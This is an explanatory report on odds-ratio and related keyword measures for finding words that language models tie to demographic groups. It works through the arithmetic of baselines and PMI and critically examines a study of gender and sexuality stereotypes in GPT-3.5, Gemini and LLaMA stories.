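# Odds-ratio keyword analysis: finding the words a language model ties to a demographic group

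## What does the method compare, and where does it come from?

Odds-ratio keyword analysis finds the words that a language model (a program that writes text, such as ChatGPT) associates with a demographic group. An auditor has the model write about several groups, counts how often each word appears, and looks for words that are more frequent in the text about one group than in the text as a whole. Researchers use the method to look for stereotypes in stories, reference letters and campaign messages.

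Ostrow and Lopez (2025) provide a typical example in *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*. They had three models that were widely used in August 2024 (GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.5 and LLaMA 2, all since superseded) write descriptions and stories about women, men, nonbinary people, gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals. Some prompts asked only for a story about a character from the group. Ostrow and Lopez then examined which words were associated with each group.

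A list of the most frequent words for each group mostly reflects the genre, in this case stories. Ostrow and Lopez made such lists, keeping only nouns, adjectives and verbs, and got much the same words every time, such as "eyes", "hair", "village" and "town". "Love" came first in GPT's and Gemini's lists for gay men, lesbians and bisexuals, so it did not distinguish those three groups. The groups' own names were also common, but only because the models had followed the prompt.

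### From counts to probabilities

The *group text* is everything a model produced from prompts about one group, and the *baseline* is the text the auditor compares it with. The *probability ratio* is a word's share of the group text divided by its share of the baseline. Dividing by the baseline removes what the groups have in common. In the invented example below, the group text about women has 10,000 words, and the baseline is the text about all seven groups, including women.

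| Word | Count in text about women | Count in text about all groups | Probability ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| eyes | 80 of 10,000 | 560 of 70,000 | 0.008 / 0.008 = 1 |
| healer | 12 of 10,000 | 21 of 70,000 | 0.0012 / 0.0003 = 4 |
| shoulders | 2 of 10,000 | 70 of 70,000 | 0.0002 / 0.001 = 0.2 |

"Eyes" would top a list of words ranked by frequency, but its ratio is 1, so the method doesn't pick it out. "Healer" is much rarer, but it is four times as common in the text about women as in the text overall.

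The shares are estimates. At each step, a language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore give a different story each time, so an auditor has to run it repeatedly and treat the resulting text as a sample. If "healer" accounts for 12 of every 10,000 words in the sampled stories about women, then 0.0012 is the estimated probability that a word taken at random from the model's writing about women is "healer".

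That figure is a *conditional probability*, the probability of one thing given another, written P(healer | women). The condition here is the prompt. The *unconditional probability*, P(healer), is the probability of the word regardless of group, and an auditor can approximate it by pooling the text about all groups. The result then depends on which groups are in the pool. For example, "healer" would look more distinctive of women if the other six groups were kinds of soldier than if they were kinds of nurse.

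### Stereotypes and representational harm

In ordinary usage, a stereotype is a fixed and oversimplified idea of a type of person. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016) use the same division to explain how people form such ideas. On their theory, the traits that come to mind first are those with a high probability in the group relative to their probability in a comparison group. For example, people think of Floridians as elderly because the over-65s are the age bracket in which Florida differs most from the rest of the United States. Only about 17% of Florida's residents are over 65, and the largest share are between 19 and 44. The theory explains the stereotype of the Irish as red-haired in the same way, though only about 10% of them are.

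The probability ratio is this same measure, applied to words instead of traits. The parallel helps explain why a ratio might pick up stereotypes that a frequency list misses. But a group's most distinctive trait can be one that few of its members have, and a word with a high ratio can likewise be rare. "Healer" had a ratio of 4 but was still little more than one word in a thousand. Bordalo and colleagues also found that the comparison group matters. When they showed people the same set of objects next to a different comparison set, people's estimates of what the first set contained moved towards whatever the new comparison made distinctive.

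Ostrow and Lopez use a different definition, based on the Stereotype Content Model, a theory from social psychology that classifies groups by how warm and how competent people think their members are. They use the odds ratio to find the words, and warmth and competence to help interpret them.

These researchers worry about *representational harm*, which comes from how a text portrays a group. It differs from *allocational harm*, in which someone loses an opportunity such as a job or a loan. A biased reference letter could do both, while a story about an invented character does the representational kind. To support the link to real injury, Ostrow and Lopez cite earlier psychological work, which found that groups seen as neither warm nor competent attract contempt and are more often harassed and neglected. That work links perceptions of a group to behaviour towards it, but it does not measure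 how reading model-written stories affects those perceptions, so this step in the argument remains an inference.

### From medicine to Wikipedia to language models

The odds ratio comes from medical statistics. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. In an example from *Odds Ratios*, a guide for readers of clinical research, patients have a 0.3 probability of dying, so their odds of dying are 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another. *Measures of frequency and effect in clinical research* compares the odds of having urinary stones in obese and non-obese patients. The odds are 233 to 1,886 for obese patients and 236 to 3,700 for non-obese patients, which gives an odds ratio of 1.94.

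The odds ratio is often used in case-control studies, where researchers compare people who have a disease with people who do not and look for differences in their pasts. Because the researchers choose how many people with the disease to include, they cannot estimate its probability from their data, but they can still calculate an odds ratio. Most early research on smoking and lung cancer used this design. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a summary odds ratio of 5.43 for 25 such studies, with individual studies ranging from 0.8 to 35.4.

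For a word, the "event" is that a given position in the text holds that word. When the event is rare, its odds and probability are nearly equal, so the two ratios are close. In the table, "healer" has an odds ratio of 4.004 and a probability ratio of 4. When language researchers use the measure, they cite Szumilas's *Explaining Odds Ratios* (2010), a three-page article in a Canadian journal of child and adolescent psychiatry.

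The term "keyword" comes from linguistics, which had its own tradition of comparing word frequencies. *The influence of the benchmark corpus on keyword analysis* (2023) quotes a 1997 definition by the linguist Mike Scott, who identifies a keyword by its "unusual frequency, by comparison with a reference corpus", rather than by high frequency. *Measuring Keyness* describes the procedure as starting from a word's relative frequency in a target corpus (here, the group text) and in a reference corpus (the baseline).

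In *Men Are Elected, Women Are Married*, Sun and Peng (2021) used the odds ratio to study gender bias in text written by people. They collected 4,425 "Career" sections and 3,429 "Personal Life" sections from the Wikipedia pages of 10,412 celebrities in eight occupations, including acting, writing, dancing and cooking. Each comparison used equal numbers of women and men from a single occupation, so that differences between occupations could not be mistaken for gender differences.

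Sun and Peng counted only events, by which they meant words, usually verbs, that signal that something happened, such as "married" or "sue". They used a detection program to find these words and kept one tally for women and one for men. For each event, they divided its odds in the men's tally by its odds in the women's. They then sorted the results so that the events most typical of men were at the top and those most typical of women were at the bottom. "Work" is about equally common for both in the career sections, so it has a ratio near 1 and appears at neither end of the list.

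A program that missed weddings in men's biographies would produce the same pattern as biased biographies, so Sun and Peng checked theirs for this kind of error. Two volunteers marked the events in 10,508 sentences by hand, and the program did about as well on sentences about women as on those about men. The researchers then took sentences in which the program had correctly found one of the 50 events most skewed toward women or the 50 most skewed toward men, swapped in 50 female and 50 male names with matching pronouns, and ran the program again. They corrected the counts where the detection rates for the two sexes differed by more than five percentage points, though most events needed little correction.

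In the career sections of female writers, the five events that leaned most towards women were "divorce", "marriage", "involve", "organize" and "wedding". For male writers they were "argue", "election", "protest", "rise" and "shoot". "Divorce" and "wedding" also led the list for women in acting, while the men's list had "arrest", "war", "sue" and "trial". The pattern of family events for women did not hold in every occupation. The list for female artists included "paint", "exhibit" and "teach", and the top five for female chefs contained no family event. The listed events were common for both sexes, ranking among the most frequent 10% for the sex they leaned towards and within the top 40% for the other.

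For example, the actors Loretta Young and Grant Withers eloped to Yuma, Arizona, in 1930. Wikipedia covered the marriage under "Career" on her page and under "Personal Life" on his.

The evidence about placement is the most persuasive part of the study. A skewed word count may reflect real differences in people's lives. If more of the male actors stood trial, "trial" will lean male even if no editor is prejudiced. But filing a wedding under "Career" is an editor's choice. The study covers only two genders and only celebrities, limits that Sun and Peng acknowledge.

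In *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model*, Wan, Pu and colleagues (2023), including Sun and Peng, extended the measure to text written by models. They used the same formula to compare adjectives and nouns in reference letters. In one of their two set-ups, the prompt gave ChatGPT only a simple description of the candidate, such as a name, an age, a gender and a university, so skewed words could no longer reflect differences between real people's lives. If letters for women dwell on warmth and letters for men on leadership, the difference has to come from the model's response to the prompt or from chance.

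Ostrow and Lopez took the idea from Wan and colleagues and applied it to seven groups. Two groups can serve as each other's baseline, but seven have no single opposite, so they divided a word's probability for each group by its probability irrespective of group. They still call the result an odds ratio, though it is a ratio of probabilities. *Who Gets Which Message?* (Islam, 2026) studies climate messages aimed at men, women and four age groups, and cites Szumilas, Sun and Peng, and Wan and colleagues for the method. It compares each age group with the other three combined.

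### Discovery and testing

The method is attractive because researchers don't have to specify the stereotype in advance. By contrast, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), a popular measure of bias that Sun and Peng also used, can only test words that the researcher supplies. It relies on word embeddings, which represent words as points in space so that words with similar uses lie close together. The researcher provides a list of female words ("she", "daughter"), a list of male words ("he", "son") and the words to be tested, and WEAT measures whether the tested words lie closer to the female or the male words.

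Sun and Peng used the odds ratio to find their events and WEAT to check them. WEAT scores run from −2 to 2, and a positive score means that the women's words lie nearer the female terms and the men's words nearer the male ones. The full text of the career sections scored between −0.24 and −0.02. The events scored 1.51 for writers and 0.88 for actors, but −0.38 for chefs and −0.41 for musicians. Sun and Peng present this as a sign that events reveal bias better than raw text does. Some of the gap may be due to selection, since the event lists had already been filtered for gender skew and the raw text had not.

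Ostrow and Lopez's study uses both approaches. In one part, they asked the models to rate each group on 22 set words for warmth and competence. All the words were favourable, because in trial runs the models often refused to apply unfavourable ones. Those ratings could not have produced "challenges", one of the words that stood out in LLaMA's stories about nonbinary characters. But an open search also produces words like "dragon", which stood out in GPT's stories about men and which no theory of stereotypes would have predicted.

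Some studies combine discovery and testing. Islam groups words for stereotypical traits into lists and counts each list as a whole, so the results again depend partly on the researcher's expectations. In *StereoTales* (2026), each prompt fixes one attribute of a character, such as religion or age, and three language models then read the story and record the values of all 19 attributes in a catalogue. This method can find links between any of those 19 attributes, but not links to anything else. *BIASEDTALES-ML* (2026) instead ranks single words by a weighted measure related to the odds ratio, and reports "adventurous" among the terms for male characters and "gentle" among those for female characters.

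Another weakness of an open search is that when the words from two sets of stories are ranked, some word will always come first, even if the model treats the groups the same. *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) therefore adds a chi-squared test, which checks whether a concept is spread across the groups more unevenly than chance would explain. The test does not identify which group causes the unevenness, so the framework also scores how much more strongly the concept is associated with one group than with the others.

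## What is calculated, and is it an odds ratio?

Studies that report an "odds ratio" for words do not all calculate the same thing. Some divide odds, others divide probabilities, and their baselines differ. The choice of baseline usually changes the numbers far more than the choice between odds and probabilities.

### Three ratios for one word

Suppose a model writes 10,000 content words (nouns, adjectives and verbs) about each of seven groups, and "justice" occurs 30 times in the text about one group and 60 times in the text about the other six combined.

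In the group text, the probability of "justice" is 30/10,000, or 0.003. This is P(w | g) for word w and group g, or p for short. The *rest baseline* is the text about every other group, where the probability, q, is 60/60,000, or 0.001. The *pooled baseline* is the text about all the groups, including the one under study, where the probability, P(w), is 90/70,000, or about 0.0013.

| Quantity | Formula | Value for "justice" |
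|---|---|---|
| Probability ratio against the pooled baseline | p / P(w) | 2.33 |
| Probability ratio against the rest baseline | p / q | 3 |
| Odds ratio against the rest baseline | [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)] | 3.006 |

Using odds instead of probabilities changes the result from 3 to 3.006, while using the pooled baseline instead of the rest baseline changes it from 3 to 2.33. Making both changes gives 2.337, so the gap between 2.33 and 3 comes almost entirely from the choice of baseline.

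The odds ratio equals the probability ratio p/q multiplied by (1 − q)/(1 − p), where p and q are the word's probabilities in the two texts. When a word makes up a tiny part of both texts, that factor is close to 1, so the two ratios are nearly equal.

Wan and colleagues do calculate a true odds ratio. For each adjective, they divide its count in the letters for men by the count of all other adjectives in those letters. They do the same for women, then divide the first result by the second. Leaving the word out of the denominator turns a probability into odds. Because they compare adjectives only with adjectives, the shares are larger than in the "justice" example, but the odds ratio is still close to the probability ratio. An adjective that makes up 5% of the adjectives in one set of letters and 2.5% in the other has a probability ratio of 2 and an odds ratio of 2.05.

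### Two definitions in one study

Ostrow and Lopez's "odds ratio" is a probability ratio, and they have described its baseline in two ways. In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, they divide a word's probability for one group by its probability given all the other groups, which is the rest baseline. In the later version, published at a conference on language processing that November, they divide by the word's probability "not conditioned on any group". Both versions have the same table of top words.

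The later wording, "not conditioned on any group", can only mean the pooled text. Read literally, it suggests text from prompts that mention no group, but all five of their story and description prompts name one. Two ask for a story about, or a description of, a character from the group. The other three ask the model to imagine a person from the group and describe them, or to imagine being such a person. One of these three tells the model not to state the person's group in its answer, but the prompt still names the group.

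A baseline from prompts that name no group would measure something different. *QueerGen*, by Sosto, Martinez Pandiani and Hollink, compares how models complete sentences about queer subjects, non-queer subjects and "unmarked" subjects, for whom the prompt gives no gender or sexuality. It scores the completions on measures such as sentiment and toxicity, but an auditor could also count words in the same three sets.

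Suppose "courage" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words in stories about each of the seven groups, but only 5 of every 10,000 in stories about an unspecified person. Against the unmarked stories, its ratio is 4 for every group, so naming any of the groups makes the model use the word more often. Against the pooled text, its ratio is 1 for every group, which hides this increase.

The unmarked baseline has its own problem, because a model asked for a story about "a character" will usually give that character a gender, and perhaps a husband or wife. Ostrow notes in *Shrill Girls and Soy Boys* (2024), the master's thesis behind the paper, that heterosexuality generally goes unmarked. If most characters in the unmarked stories are heterosexual by default, the stories about heterosexuals will have few distinctive words, and that would reflect the baseline as much as the model's associations with heterosexuals.

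### From one baseline to the other

The two baselines in Ostrow and Lopez's definitions are closely related. Let s be the share of all the words that comes from the group under study, which is 1/7 in the "justice" example. The pooled text is a mixture of the group text and the rest, so a word's probability in it is a weighted average:

P(w) = s × p + (1 − s) × q

Write R for the ratio against the rest baseline, p/q. Dividing p by the expression above, and then dividing top and bottom by q, gives the pooled ratio:

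p / P(w) = R / (sR + 1 − s)

For "justice", R is 3 and s is 1/7. The denominator is 3/7 + 6/7 = 9/7, and 3 divided by 9/7 is 2.33, as before.

The right-hand side always increases when R increases, so both baselines rank the words within a group in the same order. Ostrow and Lopez could have switched baselines without changing any entry in their table. The pooled ratio is always closer to 1, though, because the pool includes the group's own text. It also can't exceed 1/s. A word reaches that maximum if it occurs only in the group text, because q is then 0 and P(w) is s × p.

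| Ratio against the rest baseline | Pooled ratio, seven equal groups | Pooled ratio, two equal groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.75 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 4.38 | 1.82 |
| 100 | 6.60 | 1.98 |
| word occurs in the group text only | 7 | 2 |

A pooled ratio is hard to interpret without knowing how many groups are in the pool. In a study of seven equal groups, a pooled ratio of 1.8 means that the word is about twice as common in the group's text as in the rest. In a study of two equal groups, it means that the word is nine times as common. The formula Q(1 − s) / (1 − sQ) converts a published pooled ratio Q into a ratio against the rest, where s is the group's share of the pooled text.

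The agreement about order holds only within a group. Suppose one group supplies half the text, and a word is four times as common there as elsewhere. The word's pooled ratio is 1.6. If another group supplies a tenth of the text and a word is only twice as common there, the pooled ratio is 1.82. Ranking the two words together would put the weaker association first. Unequal shares are likely in practice because a model may write longer stories about some groups or refuse some requests more often. Ostrow found that refusals varied with the group and the wording of the prompt. One remedy is to calculate each word's probability separately for every group and average the results with equal weights, which gives each group the same maximum ratio.

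The pooled ratios for one word also depend on each other, because their average, weighted by each group's share of the text (s), is always 1. Each group contributes s × P(w | g)/P(w) to that average, and the sum of s × P(w | g) over all the groups is P(w). In the example, the other six groups use "justice" 10 times each on average, which gives them an average ratio of 0.78. The average of one ratio of 2.33 and six of 0.78 is 1.

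This means that a word with a ratio above 1 for one group must have a ratio below 1 for at least one other, so no word can be distinctive of every group. This is also why "courage" disappeared in the earlier example. A pooled ratio measures how a model distributes a word among the groups, not whether it uses the word too much for all of them. The rest baseline has the same limitation, because a word is above 1 on one measure whenever it is above 1 on the other.

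### A calculation in pairs

Ostrow's thesis describes another procedure, which does use odds. She divided a word's odds in one group's text by its odds in another's, for the three pairs among women, men and nonbinary people and the six pairs among gay men, lesbians, bisexuals and heterosexuals. For each group, she then merged the top words from its comparisons into one list and removed duplicates. This procedure never compares women with lesbians or men with gay men.

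Merged lists can contain words that would not stand out against either the pooled or the rest baseline. Suppose a word occurs 30 times per 10,000 in the text about women, 5 times in the text about men and 60 times in the text about nonbinary people. It is six times as common for women as for men, so it could easily enter the women's list. But it is twice as common for nonbinary people as for women, and its pooled ratio for women is 0.95, which means its rate for women is slightly below average.

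The published table probably comes from this pairwise calculation. Its 21 lists of five words, one for each combination of model and group, also appear in the thesis, and two different procedures would be unlikely to produce the same 105 entries. The later definitions may be simplified descriptions of the original method.

The two tables differ only in that the lists for gay men and bisexuals are swapped for Gemini and LLaMA. For example, "music", "curls" and "playful", from Gemini's stories, are listed for gay men in the thesis and for bisexuals in the paper. The much longer lists in the thesis's appendix agree with its table on "curls", which appears among Gemini's words for gay men but not among those for bisexuals. The later change in the paper could be a correction or a copying error, and any claim about what Gemini or LLaMA associates with these two groups depends on which it was.

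Whichever formula was behind the table, some filter, perhaps a minimum count, must have removed words that occur in only one group's stories, but none of the three definitions includes one. "Kindness" is among GPT's top five words for women, for lesbians and for heterosexuals. If the seven groups supplied equal amounts of text, their pooled ratios for the word would add up to 7, so at least one of those three groups would have a ratio of 2.33 or less. Any content word found in only one group's stories would have a ratio of 7, the 1/s ceiling, and would rank above it. With 50 texts per group, there are almost certainly more than five such words. An odds ratio between two groups has a similar problem, since it is infinite for a word that one of them lacks. The tables and the appendix list words without their ratios, so readers cannot work out what the filter was.

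### When odds and probabilities part

When an auditor counts word positions, the probabilities are nearly always small, so the odds and the probabilities are almost equal. The difference matters when the auditor instead counts the stories in which a word appears at least once, because that probability can be large. As an event becomes more likely, its probability approaches 1, but its odds can grow without limit, as *What are the odds you will read this article?* explains.

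Suppose a word appears in 80% of the stories about one group and 40% of the stories about another. The probability ratio is 2. The odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4, for the first group and 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, for the second, which makes the odds ratio 6. A reader who took the 6 to mean "six times as likely" would overstate the probability ratio threefold.

The probability ratio is easier to understand, but it has a second limit, separate from the 1/s ceiling. A word that appears in 40% of the comparison stories can't have a ratio above 2.5. The ratio's size also depends on whether one counts the stories that contain the word or the stories that lack it. If 80% of one set and 40% of the other contain the word, the sets differ by a factor of 2, but 20% and 60% lack it, which is a factor of 3. The odds ratio is 6 when counting stories with the word and 1/6 when counting stories without it, and these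 represent the same strength of association.

Williams (2022), in *On Suspicious Coincidences and Pointwise Mutual Information*, gives a medical example in which the three ratios differ. In historical smallpox data from Sheffield, about 12% of the people were unvaccinated. Roughly half of the unvaccinated died, compared with 5% of the vaccinated. An unvaccinated person was 4.9 times as likely to die as the average person in the data and about 10 times as likely as a vaccinated person. The odds of death were about 19 times as high for the unvaccinated as for the vaccinated. The unvaccinated correspond to the group under study, and death corresponds to the word.

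Williams then recalculates the figures as if half the people had been unvaccinated, keeping the death rate in each group the same. The ratio against the average drops from 4.9 to 1.8, although vaccination protects people as well as before. The other two ratios don't change. When he also adjusts the figures so that half of all the people die, the ratio between the two death rates falls to 4.4, and only the odds ratio stays at about 19.

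For text, the first adjustment is like adding more stories about one group to the pool, which would lower the pooled ratio even if the model wrote about that group in the same way. The further step is like making a word much more common overall, which rarely matters when the auditor counts word positions but could matter a lot when the auditor counts stories.

### The pooled ratio under another name

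Linguists were using the pooled ratio long before anyone applied it to language models. In 1990 Church and Hanks, in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, proposed a way to help dictionary-makers find words that tend to occur together. For two words x and y, they calculated

log₂ [ P(x, y) / (P(x) × P(y)) ]

where P(x, y) is the probability of finding the words close together. If the two had nothing to do with each other, that probability would equal P(x) × P(y), and the score would be 0. Each extra point means that the pair is twice as common relative to chance. In 44 million words of news reports from 1988, "set" followed by "off" scored 6.2, which is more than 64 times the chance rate.

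This score is usually called *pointwise mutual information*, or PMI. Applying it to demographic groups means replacing one of the words with a group. If we draw one word at random from the pooled text, the probability that it is w and comes from the text about group g is P(g) × P(w | g). Dividing by P(w) × P(g) leaves P(w | g)/P(w), the pooled ratio. PMI is the logarithm of this ratio, so ranking words by either gives the same list. "Justice", with a ratio of 2.33, has a PMI of 1.22.

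PMI's upper limit also applies here. Williams points out that PMI can never exceed the negative logarithm of either event's probability. For a group that supplies a seventh of the text, the limit is log₂ 7, or 2.81. Word pairs can score much higher because each word is rare. Church and Hanks suggested, as a very rough rule, that pairs scoring above 3 tend to be interesting. A score of 3 corresponds to a ratio of 8, which no word could reach in a study of seven equal groups, so thresholds from research on word pairs cannot simply be reused here.

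Williams explains that drug-safety researchers call the pooled probability ratio the *relative reporting ratio* and the ratio against the rest the *proportional reporting ratio*. The US Food and Drug Administration uses both to look for side effects that occur unusually often with a particular drug. If the drug accounts for one report in a thousand, the choice hardly matters, because a ratio of 3 against all other drugs becomes 2.994 against the whole database. In an audit of two or seven groups, each group is a large part of the pool, so the two ratios can differ widely.

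PMI can also compare two groups directly. Valentini, Rosati and colleagues (2021), in *On the interpretation and significance of bias metrics in texts*, subtract a word's PMI with one group from its PMI with another. The P(w) in both terms cancels, leaving the logarithm of P(w | A)/P(w | B). An auditor can therefore divide a word's pooled ratio for women by its pooled ratio for men to get the plain ratio between the two, whatever other groups were in the pool. For "justice", dividing 2.33 by the 0.78 for each of the other six groups gives 3 again.

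Valentini and colleagues applied this to Wikipedia articles from 2014. They counted how often words appeared within a window of ten words around female terms such as "she" and "daughter", and around male terms such as "he" and "son". "Nurse" was 3.73 times as likely to appear near the female terms as near the male terms. They showed that for rare words the difference in PMI is close to a log-odds ratio, the logarithm of the odds ratio, and used this to calculate a confidence interval for each result.

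## What did it show in stories about seven gender and sexuality groups?

The stories were the second half of Ostrow and Lopez's study. In the first half, they asked people and language models how society sees each of the seven groups. The answers gave them a set of known stereotypes to look for in the stories.

### Warmth, competence and a survey

In the Stereotype Content Model, which the psychologist Susan Fiske and colleagues published in 2002, warmth covers traits such as friendliness and sincerity, and competence covers traits such as confidence and independence. Most stereotypes are mixed, with a group scoring high on one and low on the other. People tend to pity groups they see as warm but incompetent and envy groups they see as competent but cold.

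Fiske's original survey covered women, men and gay men but not the other four groups, so Ostrow and Lopez ran their own with 97 people. Participants rated each group from 1 to 5 on a set of warmth and competence words, picked the most fitting word from a list that also included opposites such as "cold", and then added words of their own. The questions were about society's view of each group, and participants did not give their personal opinions. The three models answered similar questions. These are the average ratings from the survey and from GPT-3.5, as Ostrow gives them in her thesis:

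| Group | Warmth (people) | Warmth (GPT) | Competence (people) | Competence (GPT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 3.55 | 4.01 | 2.62 | 3.23 |
| Men | 2.13 | 2.94 | 3.95 | 3.90 |
| Nonbinary people | 2.60 | 3.04 | 2.27 | 2.84 |
| Gay men | 3.10 | 3.42 | 2.98 | 3.10 |
| Lesbians | 2.64 | 3.46 | 3.13 | 3.19 |
| Bisexuals | 2.88 | 3.27 | 2.82 | 2.98 |
| Heterosexuals | 3.24 | 3.31 | 3.72 | 3.76 |

GPT mostly rated the groups higher than survey respondents did, but ranked them in the same order of competence, except that it placed women third instead of sixth. LLaMA's ratings followed a similar pattern. Gemini's ratings differed most from the respondents', and it rated nonbinary people and bisexuals as warmer than every group except women.

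The words people volunteered were harsher than their ratings. Their words for nonbinary people included "confused", "weird" and "lost", and those for bisexual people included "promiscuous" and "indecisive". They described heterosexual people as "normal" and "natural". The models' words were more polite, and GPT's words for nonbinary people included "courageous" and "empathetic".

The survey is small, and 79% of the participants were between 16 and 35. Ostrow and Lopez screened them for fluent English but not for country. They note that heavy news coverage in the summer of 2024 may have influenced how people thought society saw these groups.

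Ostrow tried a more direct test on LLaMA, which she could run on her own account and inspect. She gave it sentence templates such as "[Group] are usually [key term]" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to warmth and competence words. Warmth words were more probable for every group, including men, which contradicts LLaMA's own ratings. She could not explain the discrepancy and called the results inconclusive.

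### From prompts to word lists

For the second half, Ostrow and Lopez used the five story and description prompts discussed earlier. They report running each prompt five times and getting 50 texts per group, but five prompts run five times would produce only 25. Neither the paper nor the thesis explains the difference.

They then picked out the content words with spaCy, a program that labels parts of speech. They calculated the ratios by one of the two earlier definitions and published the top five words for each group and model.

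To connect the words to the psychological theory, the researchers labelled each one as warmth, competence or neither. They started with a dictionary that psychologists had built for research on stereotypes, which sorts 14,447 words into 28 categories. Words in its morality and sociability categories counted as warmth, and words in its ability and agency categories counted as competence.

The dictionary covered only about 45% of the words. For the rest, Ostrow and Lopez used word embeddings from OpenAI. They averaged the embeddings of their 11 warmth words, did the same for competence, and measured each remaining word's cosine similarity to the two averages. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. A word counted as warmth or competence if it scored above 0.55, and if it passed for both, they assigned it to the closer one. They chose 0.55 because that threshold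 gave the best agreement with the dictionary on words the dictionary contained.

People often use opposites in similar sentences, so the embedding of "unkind" may lie close to that of "kind". A warmth label from this second step may therefore mean only that a word is about warmth, not that it describes someone as warm.

The labels also leave out most of the text, since warmth and competence words together made up at most a quarter of the story words for any group. Warmth words outnumbered competence words for most groups. The shares of competence words roughly followed the survey, but Ostrow and Lopez acknowledge that the match was looser than in the first half of the study.

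### What stood out for each group

While the frequency lists were much the same for every group, the ratio lists varied far more:

| Group | GPT-3.5 | Gemini 1.5 | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | presence, power, kindness, mountains, compassion | woman, grace, kindness, love, held | love, woman, waist, beautiful, passionate |
| Men | dragon, demeanor, appearance, courage, shoulders | knowledge, family, shoulders, physical, mischievous | man, shoulders, understanding, adventure, provide |
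| Nonbinary people | individual, character, community, friends, beacon | gender, expectations, empathy, creative, colours | gender, grace, challenges, fluid, slender |
| Gay men | love, man, town, gay, true | music, laughter, curls, playful, man | sexuality, art, young, humor, authentic |
| Lesbians | mountains, connection, kindness, woman, proud | woman, passion, justice, confident, beautiful | equality, diverse, curly, creative, loves |
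| Bisexuals | connection, vibrant, free, strong, attracted | strength, feeling, love, friends, messy | love, bright, empathy, sexual, accepting |
| Heterosexuals | family, kindness, laughter, handsome, attention | power, comfort, coffee, silence, genuine | self, lean, respect, comfortable, traditional |

For gay men and bisexuals, this report's table follows the thesis, because the paper swaps the two groups' word lists for Gemini and LLaMA. The paper's discussion fits the thesis better. It cites "messy" as a word about struggle in texts about nonbinary people, bisexuals and lesbians, but the paper's table lists it under gay men.

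Ostrow and Lopez read the lists as confirming the stereotypes from the first half. Women get warm words such as "kindness" and "compassion", and men get words for thought and action such as "knowledge", "courage" and "adventure". The thesis adds that the words tied to heterosexuals often suggest tradition or normality, and that creativity and art are common themes for the minority groups.

Some of the words fit that reading and others don't. GPT's list for women includes "power", and LLaMA's list for men includes "understanding". "Dragon", "mountains" and "coffee" are also hard to connect to any stereotype. In the thesis, which gives much longer lists, Gemini's list for heterosexuals contains "coffee" along with "bakery", "cinnamon", "sugar" and "chocolate", so one or two stories set in a bakery may have supplied all five. "Mountains" may have a similar origin. In the one GPT story about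 a woman that the thesis reproduces, the heroine lives in a village "nestled in the mountains".

One way to separate such accidents from real associations is to see which words recur across models. Only eight pairings of a word with a group appear in more than one model. Four of them are "woman" for women and for lesbians, "man" for gay men, and "gender" for nonbinary people. The other four are "kindness" and "love" for women, "love" for bisexuals, and "shoulders" for men. "Shoulders" is the only word that all three models share for a group, though in the paper's version of the table "love" for gay men would be another. The recurrence of "kindness" and "love" for women gives some support to the link between women and warmth. The link between men and competence gets no such support, because the only recurring word for men is a body part.

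None of the five words that survey respondents volunteered most often for a group appears in any model's top five for that group. The closest match is for lesbians, where respondents said "loving" and LLaMA's list has "loves". An exact match was unlikely, because the survey asked for traits and a story also contains places and objects. Still, the survey's bluntest stereotypes are missing. Respondents described lesbians as "masculine", "manly" and "butch", while Gemini's words for them include "beautiful" and "confident". "Flamboyant", the word respondents gave most often for gay men, appears only in LLaMA's long list. Any match between the stories and the survey is in broad themes, and a reader has to decide which words belong to which theme.

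### Hardship in the lists and in the stories

Ostrow and Lopez's most serious conclusion is that all three models often wrote about struggle when the character was nonbinary, bisexual or lesbian. They give the words "challenges", "justice" and "messy" as examples, and argue that this pattern makes pain the most representative part of these people's lives, even in fiction.

The top-five lists are weak evidence for this. Each of the three words appears in only one of the 21 lists, and none appears in GPT's lists. Two of the words are also ambiguous. "Justice" might come from a story about suffering injustice or from a description of someone who campaigns against it. When a model described a woman as "a passionate advocate for social justice", Ostrow and Lopez took it as an example of warmth. "Messy" could describe a life or a hairstyle, and one of Gemini's descriptions gives a woman "a messy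 bun".

The long lists give the claim more support, because GPT's lists for gay men, lesbians and bisexuals all include "struggled" and "acceptance", while its list for heterosexuals includes neither. "Challenges" is weaker evidence, because it is also in GPT's lists for women and heterosexuals. Without the ratios, readers also can't tell how strongly each word is tied to a group.

The stories themselves are more convincing. In one by GPT, a nonbinary artist called Alex lives in a village where people whisper and give sideways glances. Alex befriends a genderfluid travelling bard, paints with new confidence, and wins the village over. In one by Gemini, a bisexual carpenter called Elara loves the village elder's daughter. The elders call her "a deviant", and she leaves for a distant land where she hopes to love openly. In both stories, the conflict comes from the character's identity.

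A word list can hide this. Someone reading the list alone would probably class "beacon", one of GPT's top words for nonbinary people, as favourable, but Alex becomes "a beacon of hope" only after years of exclusion.

The stories have the opposite limitation, because they show that a model can write such a plot but not how often it does. The thesis reproduces nine texts: three about women, three about men, two about bisexuals and one about a nonbinary person. Ostrow says her examples for women and men do not represent every output. None of the texts is about a gay man, a lesbian or a heterosexual person, so a reader cannot check whether heterosexual characters face as much trouble of other kinds.

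The evidence about lesbians is the weakest. The paper quotes a text in which a lesbian faces "discrimination and marginalization". In the thesis, those words come from LLaMA's description of "a 30-year-old bisexual woman". LLaMA may have used the same phrase about a lesbian in another text, but the thesis does not include such a text.

Some of the nine texts also include details that don't fit the stereotypes. LLaMA's advocate for social justice has broad shoulders, a strong jawline and a sharp tongue. GPT describes a muscular man whose eyes show "determination and kindness". The man who grows "stronger and more confident", one of the paper's examples of competence, is an accountant who takes up rock climbing. LLaMA wrote that text after adding its own words to the prompt, including "just a random guy".

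Ostrow and Lopez note that Dhingra and colleagues had already found a pattern similar to the hardship finding in a 2023 study of how language models describe queer people. Someone would need to read all the texts and count how many about each group center on rejection to find out how common the pattern is.

### Refusals and safety filters

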